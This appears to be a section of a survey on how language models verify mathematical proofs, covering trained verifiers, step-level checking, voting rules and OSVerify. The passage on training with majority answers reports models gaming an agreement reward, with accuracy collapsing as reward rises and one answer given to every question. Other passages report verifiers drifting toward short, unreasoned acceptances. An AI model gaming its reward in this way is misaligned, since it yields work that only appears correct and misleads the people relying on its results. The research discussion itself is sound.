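The length of the reviews caused a second problem. Early in training, the verifier usually accepted proofs in a few words but needed more to explain a rejection. If every review has equal weight in an update, each word in a short review counts for more, and the model drifts toward quick acceptances with almost no reasoning. Giving every word equal weight instead leads to long, repetitive reviews. The team avoided both outcomes by mixing the two weightings.

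NVIDIA's team also trained a verifier on text written by models, including 236,360 reviews of proofs and 52,016 reviews of reviews. To see how this changed Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moshkov and colleagues tested three versions on 300 difficult proofs, using the jury of outside models to decide which were correct. A version accepted a proof only if all eight reviews it wrote gave the proof full marks.

| Version | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
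|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained on written examples, including reviews | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |

If half the proofs in a set were correct, about 71% of those the original model accepted would be correct, compared with 87% for the version trained on reviews. However, the trained version rejects most correct proofs. That is tolerable in a search, where the system can revise a rejected proof and try again, but much less so for a mathematician with a single proof to check. These rates also depend on the jury, which had been too generous at the IMO.

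Labels can also come from a proof assistant. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) trains a small verifier on 10,264 proofs with a label from Lean for each step, so the training data depends less on the output of other models. The project's test set still relies on a model to confirm that the written steps match the formal proof.

### Learning to check and learning to solve

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how solving and checking affect each other in three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. The training batches for judging contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In both cases, the reward was based on an answer key.

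| Measure | Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at checking another model's solutions | 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| | 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| | 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy at solving problems | 1.5B | – | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| | 3B | – | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| | 7B | – | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems had little effect on the smallest model's checking, which remained worse than chance, and it made the mid-sized model worse at checking. Models trained to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and they wrote much less. The largest model trained to check averaged 1,152 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with 4,458 for the one trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best solving score, 40.3%.

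Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to check is better at detecting when a solution needs rechecking, and writes less text on checks that change nothing. To test this, they gave models the start of a solution with a mistake planted in it. The model trained to check recovered from the mistake much more often. However, the models were small, the problems had final answers, and a solution counted as correct if its answer matched the key, even if the reasoning was bad.

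NVIDIA's figures suggest that training Nemotron to write proofs made it stricter when judging them but hardly more reliable. If half the proofs in a set were correct, about 74% of those it accepted would be correct, compared with 71% for the original model.

### Training on the majority answer

Some researchers have tried to train models without an answer key, experts or a verifier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every solution that agreed with it. This works only for problems that have a final answer.

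On two sets of contest problems, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as a copy trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a larger and harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved just as quickly at first, but its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while its reward rose sharply. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

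The reward explains why. It measures agreement, and a model that answers "12" to every question agrees with itself perfectly.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the mathematics for a single problem. If the majority answer has probability p, and training runs until it has fully optimized the reward for that answer, the new probability p* satisfies

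p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the factor is 2, a wrong answer has a 60% share, and the right answer has 40%. After three updates the wrong answer has 92% and the right one 8%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

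Their experiments mostly fit this account. The team tried five ways of rewarding agreement or confidence, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly every setting. Even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, this only raised its confidence in its original answer, right or wrong. Training on a problem the model got wrong could still help it solve a different one, so the early gains are real.

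*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wrong majority answers cause the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when those answers were removed from the training signal. Removing them requires knowing the correct answers, so the method is more useful for explaining the collapse than for preventing it.

The number of problems also affects whether training is stable. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. It proposes that a habit that affects every answer, such as a preference for one number, earns a reward on all the problems at once, while learning to solve one problem earns a reward only on that problem. On this account, the total reward for the habit grows with the number of problems.

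Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage. One is to keep 1% of the problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaks. Another is to take the majority answers from the original model and never update them, which kept training stable and worked about as well. The last is to train on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right. This delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training on true answers. As of October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

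DeepSeek's method is safer than majority voting because it starts from expert scores and counts a criticism only if a second check confirms a specific fault. He et al. group it with compilers and Lean as a source of external rewards, whose reliability doesn't depend on the model's own judgments. That grouping seems too generous, because Lean applies fixed rules, whereas DeepSeek's verifier is a language model that learned in the last two rounds from labels it had helped to produce. Shafayat's first remedy would suit this situation, since a small set of new proofs, graded by experts and kept out of training, could show whether the verifier was still improving or only matching its own earlier labels.

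## Checking a proof one step at a time

Most of the verifiers described so far read a whole proof and return one verdict. They can miss a small fault, because a proof with nineteen good steps and one bad one looks mostly right. They may also fill in a missing reason instead of flagging the gap. When they reject a proof, the author can't tell from a single verdict what to repair.

Checking step by step replaces the single verdict with many small ones:

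1. List every claim in the proof, including those tucked into phrases such as "it follows that".
2. Next to each claim, write down everything it depends on: earlier claims, assumptions, definitions and outside theorems.
3. Check each claim with only those premises in view.

### A worked example

Here is a proof, with a gap in one step, that √2 + √3 is irrational, meaning it does not equal any fraction of whole numbers.

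| Step | Claim | Depends on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √2 and √3 are irrational | A standard theorem: the square root of a prime is irrational | Yes |
| 2 | √6 = √2 · √3 is irrational | 1 | No |
| 3 | Suppose r = √2 + √3 is rational | Assumption | – |
| 4 | r² = 5 + 2√6 | Definition of r | Yes |
| 5 | √6 = (r² − 5)/2 is rational | 3, 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Steps 2 and 5 contradict each other, so r is irrational | 2, 3, 5 | Yes |

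Someone reading straight through will probably accept step 2, because √6 is irrational. But step 2 has only one support in the dependency list, so the checker has to ask whether the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. It isn't, because √2 and √8 are both irrational and their product is 4.

The list also shows which later steps the error affects. Steps 3 to 5 don't use step 2, so they remain valid, but step 6 does, so the theorem is still unproved. A short argument repairs step 2. If √6 = a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 6b², so a is even. Writing a = 2c gives 2c² = 3b², so b is even too, which contradicts "lowest terms".

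A capable checker can go wrong by proving the result itself instead of checking the steps it was given. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, point out that if a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, a separate proof that A implies C does not show that either step is right. For example, a checker's own proof that √2 + √3 is irrational would not show whether step 2 is correct.

Their system splits a proof into small transitions, looks for the earliest suspicious one, and checks it according to its type. For instance, if the proof replaces its goal with a new one, the new goal has to imply the old one. The system checks some transitions in Lean, provided the formal version matches the original claim. On 350 olympiad-style problems, it gave the right result 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the same model, GPT-5.4, judged the proofs directly. For a flawed proof, the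 right result meant naming the exact step with the first error. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75%. The system changes several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting the proof.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. Sun's agent records three kinds of premise for each step: statements from the proof itself, outside results, and routine background facts. It leaves a step open until every outside result has a proof or a precise source, and calls a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error. Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from First Proof that experts had already judged, and averaged the figures over three runs.

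| Method | Wrong proofs missed (of 10) | Correct proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, with premises recorded | 0 | 3 |

Both step-by-step methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so the test gives little evidence about whether recording premises adds anything to reading one sentence at a time. Even their advantage over whole-proof checking is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked once to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, though Sun suspects that its training included First Proof material.

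The agent's three false rejects came from conventions that specialists don't write down. Two proofs of the same result needed the diagonal entries of a matrix to be positive. Specialists assume this, but the stated condition allows zeros. The third proof needed a group to be linear, which is also a standard assumption in that field. A strict checker reports a gap when a proof relies on a convention that isn't listed among the premises.

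### QED's two stages

QED, the open-source proof-writing system, checks the structure of a proof before its individual inferences. An and colleagues divide the work into six phases.

| Phase | What the verifier checks | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theorem matches the original problem word for word | A proof of an easier or different statement |
| 2 | The proof covers every part of the problem and contains a real argument | Missing parts, or a sketch or literature survey in place of a proof |
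| 3 | Each cited source exists, contains the exact statement, and applies here | Invented, misquoted or misused theorems |
| 4 | The subgoals form a tree leading to the theorem, with no loops or loose ends | Circular arguments and subgoals that nobody proved |
| 5 | The proof obeys any extra rules from human experts | Faults that a specialist knows to look for |
| 6 | Each inference and calculation is valid | Local errors, and hard steps passed over with "clearly" |

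Phases 1 to 5 make up the first stage, and phase 6 runs only if the proof passes all of them. This gives each stage a narrower task and avoids checking pages of algebra in a proof of the wrong theorem.

Phase 4 turns each condition of a cited theorem into a separate subgoal. A proof that uses the intermediate value theorem would need a subgoal to show that the function is continuous on the whole interval. That would expose the earlier mistake with 1/x, which is undefined at 0.

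In phase 6, the verifier writes out each claim, quotes its justification, lists its dependencies and marks it as pass, fail or uncertain. The generator must tag the steps that are both new and difficult and write them out in full. The verifier then looks for vague language inside the tags and for hard steps that the generator left untagged. It also flags routine steps that the generator has presented as important.

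An and colleagues removed some of these parts and reran QED on two probability problems it had solved. Without phase 3, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. Without the tags, the generator worked out an easy lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. Two problems are too few to show how often these parts prevent such failures.

### Measuring verifiers by the step

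Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags. Suppose three steps of a ten-step proof are wrong, and a verifier flags four steps, two of them wrong. Its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%. A verifier can also reject a bad proof but misidentify which step is wrong. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts this error separately from false accepts and false rejects.

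The best-known test of step-by-step proof checking, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent contest problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. A step counts as wrong if it is false, lacks enough justification or builds on an earlier wrong step. Under the last rule, one early mistake can make a long run of steps count as wrong, and a verifier gets credit for each one it flags.

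Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers fail mainly by accepting almost everything. The percentages below follow from their published averages.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |

Many of the accepted steps were plausible but unsupported. Pandit and colleagues describe two cases in which the open model Seed-OSS-36B disagreed with the human graders. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equation held at one point, then treated it as an identity between polynomials and matched their coefficients. That doesn't follow, because x² and x + 2 both equal 4 at x = 2 but have different coefficients. Seed-OSS accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

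The second case was a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 about a real number α that is not an even integer. Claude wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β, but considered only odd m with β at least 2/3. The graders objected that it had skipped the branch where m is even and β is below 1/3, which includes numbers such as 2.1. They also wanted an explicit explanation of how the proof used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how multiples of a number spread out. Seed-OSS accepted this step too.

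Asking models to label every step of a proof helped strong models more than weak ones. The researchers had 23 models look for the first error in each proof, either by naming it directly or labeling every step. They scored the results with balanced F1, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs and is low if either is low. Labeling every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered the scores of 11 models, and it doesn't help a model that approves nearly every step.

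Those models are now old, but scores on the test have barely changed. Wang, Singh and colleagues reran the step-labeling test with GPT-5.4 and the original prompt in *Reasoning Jury* (August 2026). GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, against 85.8 for GPT-5 the year before. When they used their own, more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus had a precision of 81.7% but a recall of 62.5%, so it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

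*LeanPRM* reports scores for newer models, which labeled the steps of each proof and were then scored on whether they judged the whole proof correctly. The average of their accuracy on correct proofs and their accuracy on incorrect proofs was 86% for Claude Fable 5.1, 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on this measure in 2025, though with a different prompt.

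The flat scores are surprising because models have become far better at writing proofs in that time. One reason may be that people disagree about how much justification a step needs, and so do models. In the *LeanPRM* training data, the most common first error was an unjustified assumption. But when Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 of the steps flagged for this, it judged 13 correct and justified. In some of these, the mathematics was probably sound and only the Lean version had failed.

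These scores also don't measure the quality of the verifier's explanations. When *AdvancedMathBench* graded explanations as well as verdicts, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a balanced F1 of only 65.1.

### Rewriting a proof as modules

Most proofs don't come with a dependency list, so somebody has to write one. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model do it by rewriting the proof as self-contained modules in ordinary language. Each module has premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. It can use the conclusions of other modules and inherit assumptions from the section it belongs to, such as "let S be a vector space". The method has four stages:

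1. A model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to repair anything.
2. The model compares the modules with the original and sends back any that change its meaning.
3. A verifier checks each module separately. It sees the statements of the other modules that this one uses, and assumes they are true.
4. A calibrator, which is another call to the model, compares the reported errors with the original proof and removes any that came from the rewriting.

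In one example from problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, a proof showed that a set S could not contain both d and −d, but later treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two passages were some distance apart in the original proof, while the rewritten version gave the verifier the earlier result right beside the step that misused it.

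The hardest test used 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, checking by module had a recall of 66% and a precision of 77%, compared with 54% and 76% for checking the whole proof at once. The difference in recall is about three errors. The researchers used another model to match reported errors to the referees' findings, and they disagreed with two of the eight matches they looked at.

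They ran two larger tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs on the Hard2Verify proofs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but checking by module flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. The other test used 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. Checking by module found more of these errors and raised fewer other objections, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Some of the other objections may have been right, since the papers' authors had not necessarily found every mistake.

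The extra checking is expensive in relative terms. These are the average costs of one run with GPT-5.4 mini:

| Material | Whole proof at once | Module by module |
|---|---|---|
| Contest proof | 1.9 cents | 16.5 cents |
| Research paper | 9.5 cents | 97 cents |

For contest proofs, just over half the cost of the modular method went on rewriting the proof and checking the rewrite.

Rewriting the proof seems to matter more than splitting it into steps. When Barkallah and colleagues skipped the rewriting and had the model judge each original step with the full solution in view, the model became more cautious about flagging errors. It took six runs to reach the recall that whole-proof checking achieved in one. Showing the model only the problem and a single step worked even worse, partly because the model couldn't tell when a step relied on an earlier error. But the model did better judging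 the whole rewritten proof at once than judging the original, so writing down the premises helps even without separate checks.

The method depended on the calibrator judging whether reported errors were real. When the calibrator only matched those errors to the original steps, the method did worse than ordinary whole-proof checking.

### Errors between the steps

An obvious objection to all this is that every step can be valid while the proof as a whole fails. Consider a circular argument:

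- n is even because n + 2 is even.
- n + 2 is even because n is even.

Both inferences are valid, but for n = 3 both claims are false. A verifier that checks each claim while assuming the other will pass them both. The dependency list makes this loop easy to find. In a sound proof, the claims can be ordered so that each uses only earlier ones, and a short program can test whether such an order exists. QED and pseudo-formalization both forbid loops for this reason. The test covers only the dependencies on the list. If a proof cites a textbook theorem whose own proof relies on the result in question, the argument is circular, but the program won't detect it.

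A definition can also shift between steps. One lemma might show that every natural number has a reciprocal, taking the natural numbers to start at 1, while another counts 0 as a natural number. Each lemma is correct on its own, but together they imply that 0 has a reciprocal. Barkallah and colleagues have each module state its definitions, and their verifier compares these definitions whenever one module uses another's result.

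A proof that n² is positive for every integer n might miss a case by covering only n > 0 and n < 0. Both cases are handled correctly, but the theorem is false at n = 0. A checker can catch this by adding the hidden claim, "every integer is either positive or negative", to the list of claims to check. FaithSieve does this whenever a proof splits into cases.

Some faults are visible only from the whole proof, so a global pass is still necessary. For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues added a check that the theorem in the proof answers the original problem. They also compared the complete rewrite with the original to look for missing definitions or changes such as "almost every" becoming "every". These checks are narrower than judging whether the proof is correct, and they don't require the model to judge every inference again. But the model still has to read a long text, so it can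 overlook something.

The global pass can also keep a correct proof from being rejected when a step-by-step checker flags a gap that the proof fills later. In the First Proof test, the calibrator can remove such a flag only by quoting the passage in the original proof that supplies the missing reasoning.

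## Repeating the review and deciding when to accept

A model may accept a proof in one review and reject it in the next. Repeating the review is easy, but the user has to decide how many reviews to run, which models should write them, and what to do when the verdicts differ.

The most familiar rule is a majority vote, which accepts a proof if more than half of the reviews pass it. A stricter rule accepts a proof only if no review finds a fault that a second check confirms. This rule suits proofs better because one real fault invalidates a proof, however many reviewers miss it.

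### Why a majority can mislead

Suppose a long proof contains one false inequality, and each review has a 10% chance of noticing it. Out of 64 reviews, about six will report the inequality and the rest will pass the proof, so a majority vote would accept the proof. But those six reviews identify a specific line, which anyone can check directly.

A majority vote among reviews can also mislead when each review is fairly accurate. Suppose 30% of proofs are correct, and a review passes 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proofs if the reviews' errors are independent.

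| Rule | Correct proofs accepted (of 300) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 700) | Correct share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review passes | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| Two of two pass | 271 | 28 | 91% |
| At least two of three pass | 298 | 73 | 80% |
| Three of three pass | 257 | 6 | 98% |

The majority rule does worse than requiring two unanimous passes because it accepts split verdicts. A proof with two passes and one rejection has only a 38% chance of being correct. A rejection is stronger evidence than a pass because these reviews are 16 times as likely to reject a wrong proof as a correct one (80% against 5%), but only 4.75 times as likely to pass a correct proof as a wrong one.

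When the verdict is split, a user can send the proof to a more reliable check instead of accepting or rejecting it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policies for combining a cheap, unreliable check with an expensive, reliable one use two thresholds. In the example, a user could accept proofs with three passes, send those with two to an expert, and reject those with one, which have less than a 1% chance of being correct.

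Requiring a proof to pass every review becomes impractical as the number of reviews grows. If each review wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, only about 4% (0.95⁶⁴) of correct proofs will pass 64 independent reviews. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule "reject if any of 16 reviews rejects" with two small models. Under this rule, one model rejected no correct proofs on Hard2Verify's contest proofs, but on proofs for Putnam and First Proof problems, both models always rejected more than 10% of the correct ones.

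The second check matters because even good error-finders raise false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that a GPT-5-based checker had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%). If a second check dismisses 98% of false objections, the 5% false-alarm rate in the example falls to 0.1%, and 94% of correct proofs pass all 64 reviews. The second check is a form of meta-verification, used to decide whether to accept a proof rather than to train a verifier.

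### Independent reviews and shared blind spots

If each of 64 independent reviews has a 10% chance of seeing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is

0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.1%. A second check that wrongly dismisses a fifth of real objections would lower each review's chance to 8% and raise the overall miss rate to about 0.5%, which is still small.

The calculation fails if the model cannot detect the flaw. Suppose a model applies the rule that a function has a maximum or minimum wherever its slope is zero. The rule is false for x³, which has zero slope at x = 0 but neither a maximum nor a minimum there. A proof that relies on this rule will pass all 64 of the model's reviews.

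Repeated passes also add less evidence when the reviews share errors. In the earlier example, one pass raised the chance that a proof was correct from 30% to 67%, and a second independent pass raised it to 91%. If the second review always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 67%.

Real reviewers are somewhere in between. If 5% of flaws lie in blind spots and each review has a 10% chance of catching each of the others, 64 reviews will miss 5.1% of all flaws, and a thousand will still miss 5%.

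Experiments show similar diminishing returns. Nie and colleagues measured the share of wrong proofs that the small model GPT-OSS-120B could reject without rejecting more than 5% of correct ones. Increasing the number of votes per proof from 16 to 64 changed this share from 41.4% to 39.7% on contest proofs and left it at 35.6% on research proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, extra reviews helped models choose the best of several proofs, but the benefit leveled off at about 32 reviews per proof. In the same study's test where GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 wrong olympiad proofs, neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare with solved the problem.

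Reviews by different models should share fewer blind spots, but in the study of generative verifiers, averaging several judges' scores generally did no better than using the best judge alone. Weak judges can outweigh a strong one in an average. A rule based on confirmed faults might use the same judges better, since even a weak reviewer can find a fault that the others missed. It still can't catch errors that every model misses, such as those in NVIDIA's 2026 olympiad proofs, which models from four companies graded generously.

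### Consistency and accuracy

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues gave each model the same proof and prompt three times and measured consistency as the share of proofs for which all three verdicts matched. The small open models trailed the frontier models by up to about 10% in accuracy, with correct and wrong proofs weighted equally, and by up to about 25% in consistency. Giving a model more time to reason made it more consistent.

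The results also suggest that repeated reviews are far from independent. On one set of olympiad proofs, the small model Qwen3.5-35B had an accuracy of 75.5% and gave the same verdict in all three reviews for 76.8% of the proofs. If each review independently had a 75.5% chance of being right on every proof, all three verdicts would match only about 45% of the time. The model probably finds some proofs easy and repeatedly misjudges others.

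A highly consistent reviewer is convenient because it gives the user the same verdict each time, but repeating its review adds little, since it may make the same mistake on every run. An inconsistent reviewer is unreliable on any single run, but its repeated reviews may together find more errors.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), an older test, asked models to find errors in scientific papers. Over eight runs, they rarely found the same error again. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, but only 6.1% of its reports were right. Pooling reports from repeated runs would cover more errors, but it would also give the reader many false alarms unless the reports were filtered first.

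Varying the prompt can produce more varied reviews from a single model. Naik and colleagues built a panel of 12 calls to the same model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialized prompts, such as one for checking how the proof uses theorems and one for attacking the proof. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls pass it. On the olympiad proofs above, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92%.

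The threshold of eight was chosen to maximize accuracy on a set of graded proofs, with correct and wrong proofs weighted equally, so it isn't a general rule. Someone checking a large batch in which few proofs are correct would want a higher threshold, or would want to look more closely at objections raised by a minority of the reviews.

### Searching with many proofs

Repeated reviews can guide the search for a proof as well as judge the result. DeepSeekMath-V2's contest search, with its 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, starts with 4,096 reviews in all. Shao and colleagues describe each later round as follows:

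1. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
2. It pairs each proof with eight of its reviews, favoring those that report a problem.
3. For each pair, the model writes a revised proof that responds to the review. This gives 512 new proofs.
4. The new proofs join the pool for the next round.

The search stops early only if a proof passes all 64 of its reviews. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, such a proof has only about a 4% chance of passing them all. This strict test can still work when the search produces many proofs, because a pool with 100 correct versions would contain about four that pass.

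The search also gives wrong proofs many chances to pass. If a verifier passes 1% of wrong proofs and a system submits 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Revision can make this worse because each revised proof responds to faults the verifier found, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones it can't detect. DeepSeek used one model to write, review and revise the proofs, which makes the model more likely to miss its own errors.

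Reviewing every proof many times also takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes a method that uses less. A model first runs a knockout tournament, comparing proofs in pairs and eliminating the weaker one until a small group remains. It then reviews each remaining proof many times and picks the one with the highest average score. Cutting 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and reviewing each of those 16 proofs 32 times takes another 512 model calls. Reviewing all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 model calls.

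On a hard problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, this method chose a correct proof in half of its runs, while a simpler baseline never did. But a tournament only ranks proofs, so it produces a winner even if all 256 are wrong. The system therefore needs a separate rule for deciding whether to accept the winner.

### What QED's 17 accepted proofs show

QED's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. With only 17 accepted proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level used in the earlier calculation.

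The record looks better when measured by how often the verifier passes a wrong proof. If all 197 rejected candidates were wrong, the verifier passed none of 197 wrong proofs, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.5% on that rate. The two limits are consistent, because a verifier that passed 1.5% of about 200 wrong proofs would accept three, and three wrong proofs alongside 17 correct ones would make up 15% of the accepted proofs.

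Both limits assume that the candidates were independent, but they were not. QED revises its proofs in response to the verifier's objections, so many candidates are drafts of the same argument. To save the experts' time, An and colleagues asked for at most one assessment per problem outside probability theory, so several of the 17 may be proofs of the same few probability problems. If the 17 were equivalent to only five independent trials, the upper limit on the share of accepted proofs that are wrong would rise from 16% to 45%.

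The count covers only runs in which GPT-5.5 checked the proof. It excludes the run in which Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and verified the proof for one of the five solved projects. Experts accepted that proof too, but it provides little evidence about the GPT-5.5 verifier. The GPT-5.5 verifier may also have a clean record partly because it rejected correct proofs.

### How OSVerify confirms faults

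OSVerify applies the rule about confirmed faults directly, with one agent (the proposer) to suggest errors and another (the validator) to judge them. Nie and colleagues reasoned that finding an error means searching the whole proof, while confirming one means examining a single claim. The process has four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each part again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole proof.
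2. The proposer examines each piece with the full proof still in view. It lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the proof.
3. The validator reads the problem, the proof and one proposed error, and labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The system rejects the proof if, for any one error, the share of "substantial" labels reaches a chosen cutoff.

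The votes here are on one specific objection, so a fault that the proposer found only once can still get the proof rejected. With sixteen reviews of the whole proof, the majority would probably have been to accept it.

Nie and colleagues tested several rules with GPT-OSS-120B, a weak model they chose in order to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the verifier to solve. The table gives the percentage of wrong proofs that each rule rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. A zero means the rule couldn't stay within that limit.

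| Rule | Putnam contest proofs | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Reject if any of 16 reviews rejects | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reject only if all 16 reject | 19.7 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| Best cutoff for 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

The difference matters most when correct proofs are rare. If a is the share of proofs that are correct, and T and F are the shares of correct and wrong proofs that the verifier accepts, the number of proofs an expert has to read for each correct one is

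1 + (1 − a)F / (aT).

Suppose one proof in 100 is correct and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones. At the rejection rates for the Putnam proofs, an expert would read about 65 accepted proofs for each correct one after voting, 32 after OSVerify, and 12 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

The researchers chose the cutoffs for OSVerify and for the voting rule with the best cutoff using the test proofs themselves, so those results are somewhat optimistic. They also set cutoffs using 100 other correct Putnam proofs, aiming to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and two of 50 correct ones, while voting needed such a high bar for rejection that it rejected none. On the First Proof problems, which are closest to real research, even the trained version passed almost 38% of the wrong proofs, though a stronger model might do better.

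OSVerify's validator can also be added to other methods, such as the one Barkallah and colleagues developed, which checks a proof module by module. On the Hard2Verify proofs, that method couldn't reject any wrong proofs by voting if it had to accept every correct one. When the validator decided which errors counted, the method rejected 92.6% of the wrong proofs.

### Errors in research papers

The best-documented case of repeated review on a research paper comes from *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026). The Manin constant is a number attached to certain elliptic curves, and mathematicians had conjectured for more than 50 years that it is always 1 or −1. ChatGPT-6 Pro produced the first proof of the conjecture. Other AI agents then found a cleaner argument, and Chi checked their output 12 times with Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) and Claude Opus 5.5. It passed every check.

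Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. It found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that extends the rationals. The error affected three places in the proof, but it was repairable, and the theorem still holds. OSVerify suggested a fix, and a second run, with GPT-6 Astra, found no more errors.

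Twelve misses in a row suggest a shared blind spot, but they could also be chance. If each check independently had a 10% chance of finding the error, all 12 would miss it 28% of the time. A single OSVerify run also makes many model calls, so comparing it with 12 ordinary reviews doesn't show how much of its success came from the method rather than from extra computation or a different model. Liu is an author of both the OSVerify paper and the Manin paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

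Liu describes a more serious case involving an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture about two bases in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

OSVerify also reported errors in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed, which covered problems such as the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions and unit distances in the plane. Nie and colleagues call the errors nontrivial and write that correcting them was important for the statements and proofs. But the main conclusions of all 11 papers held after revision.

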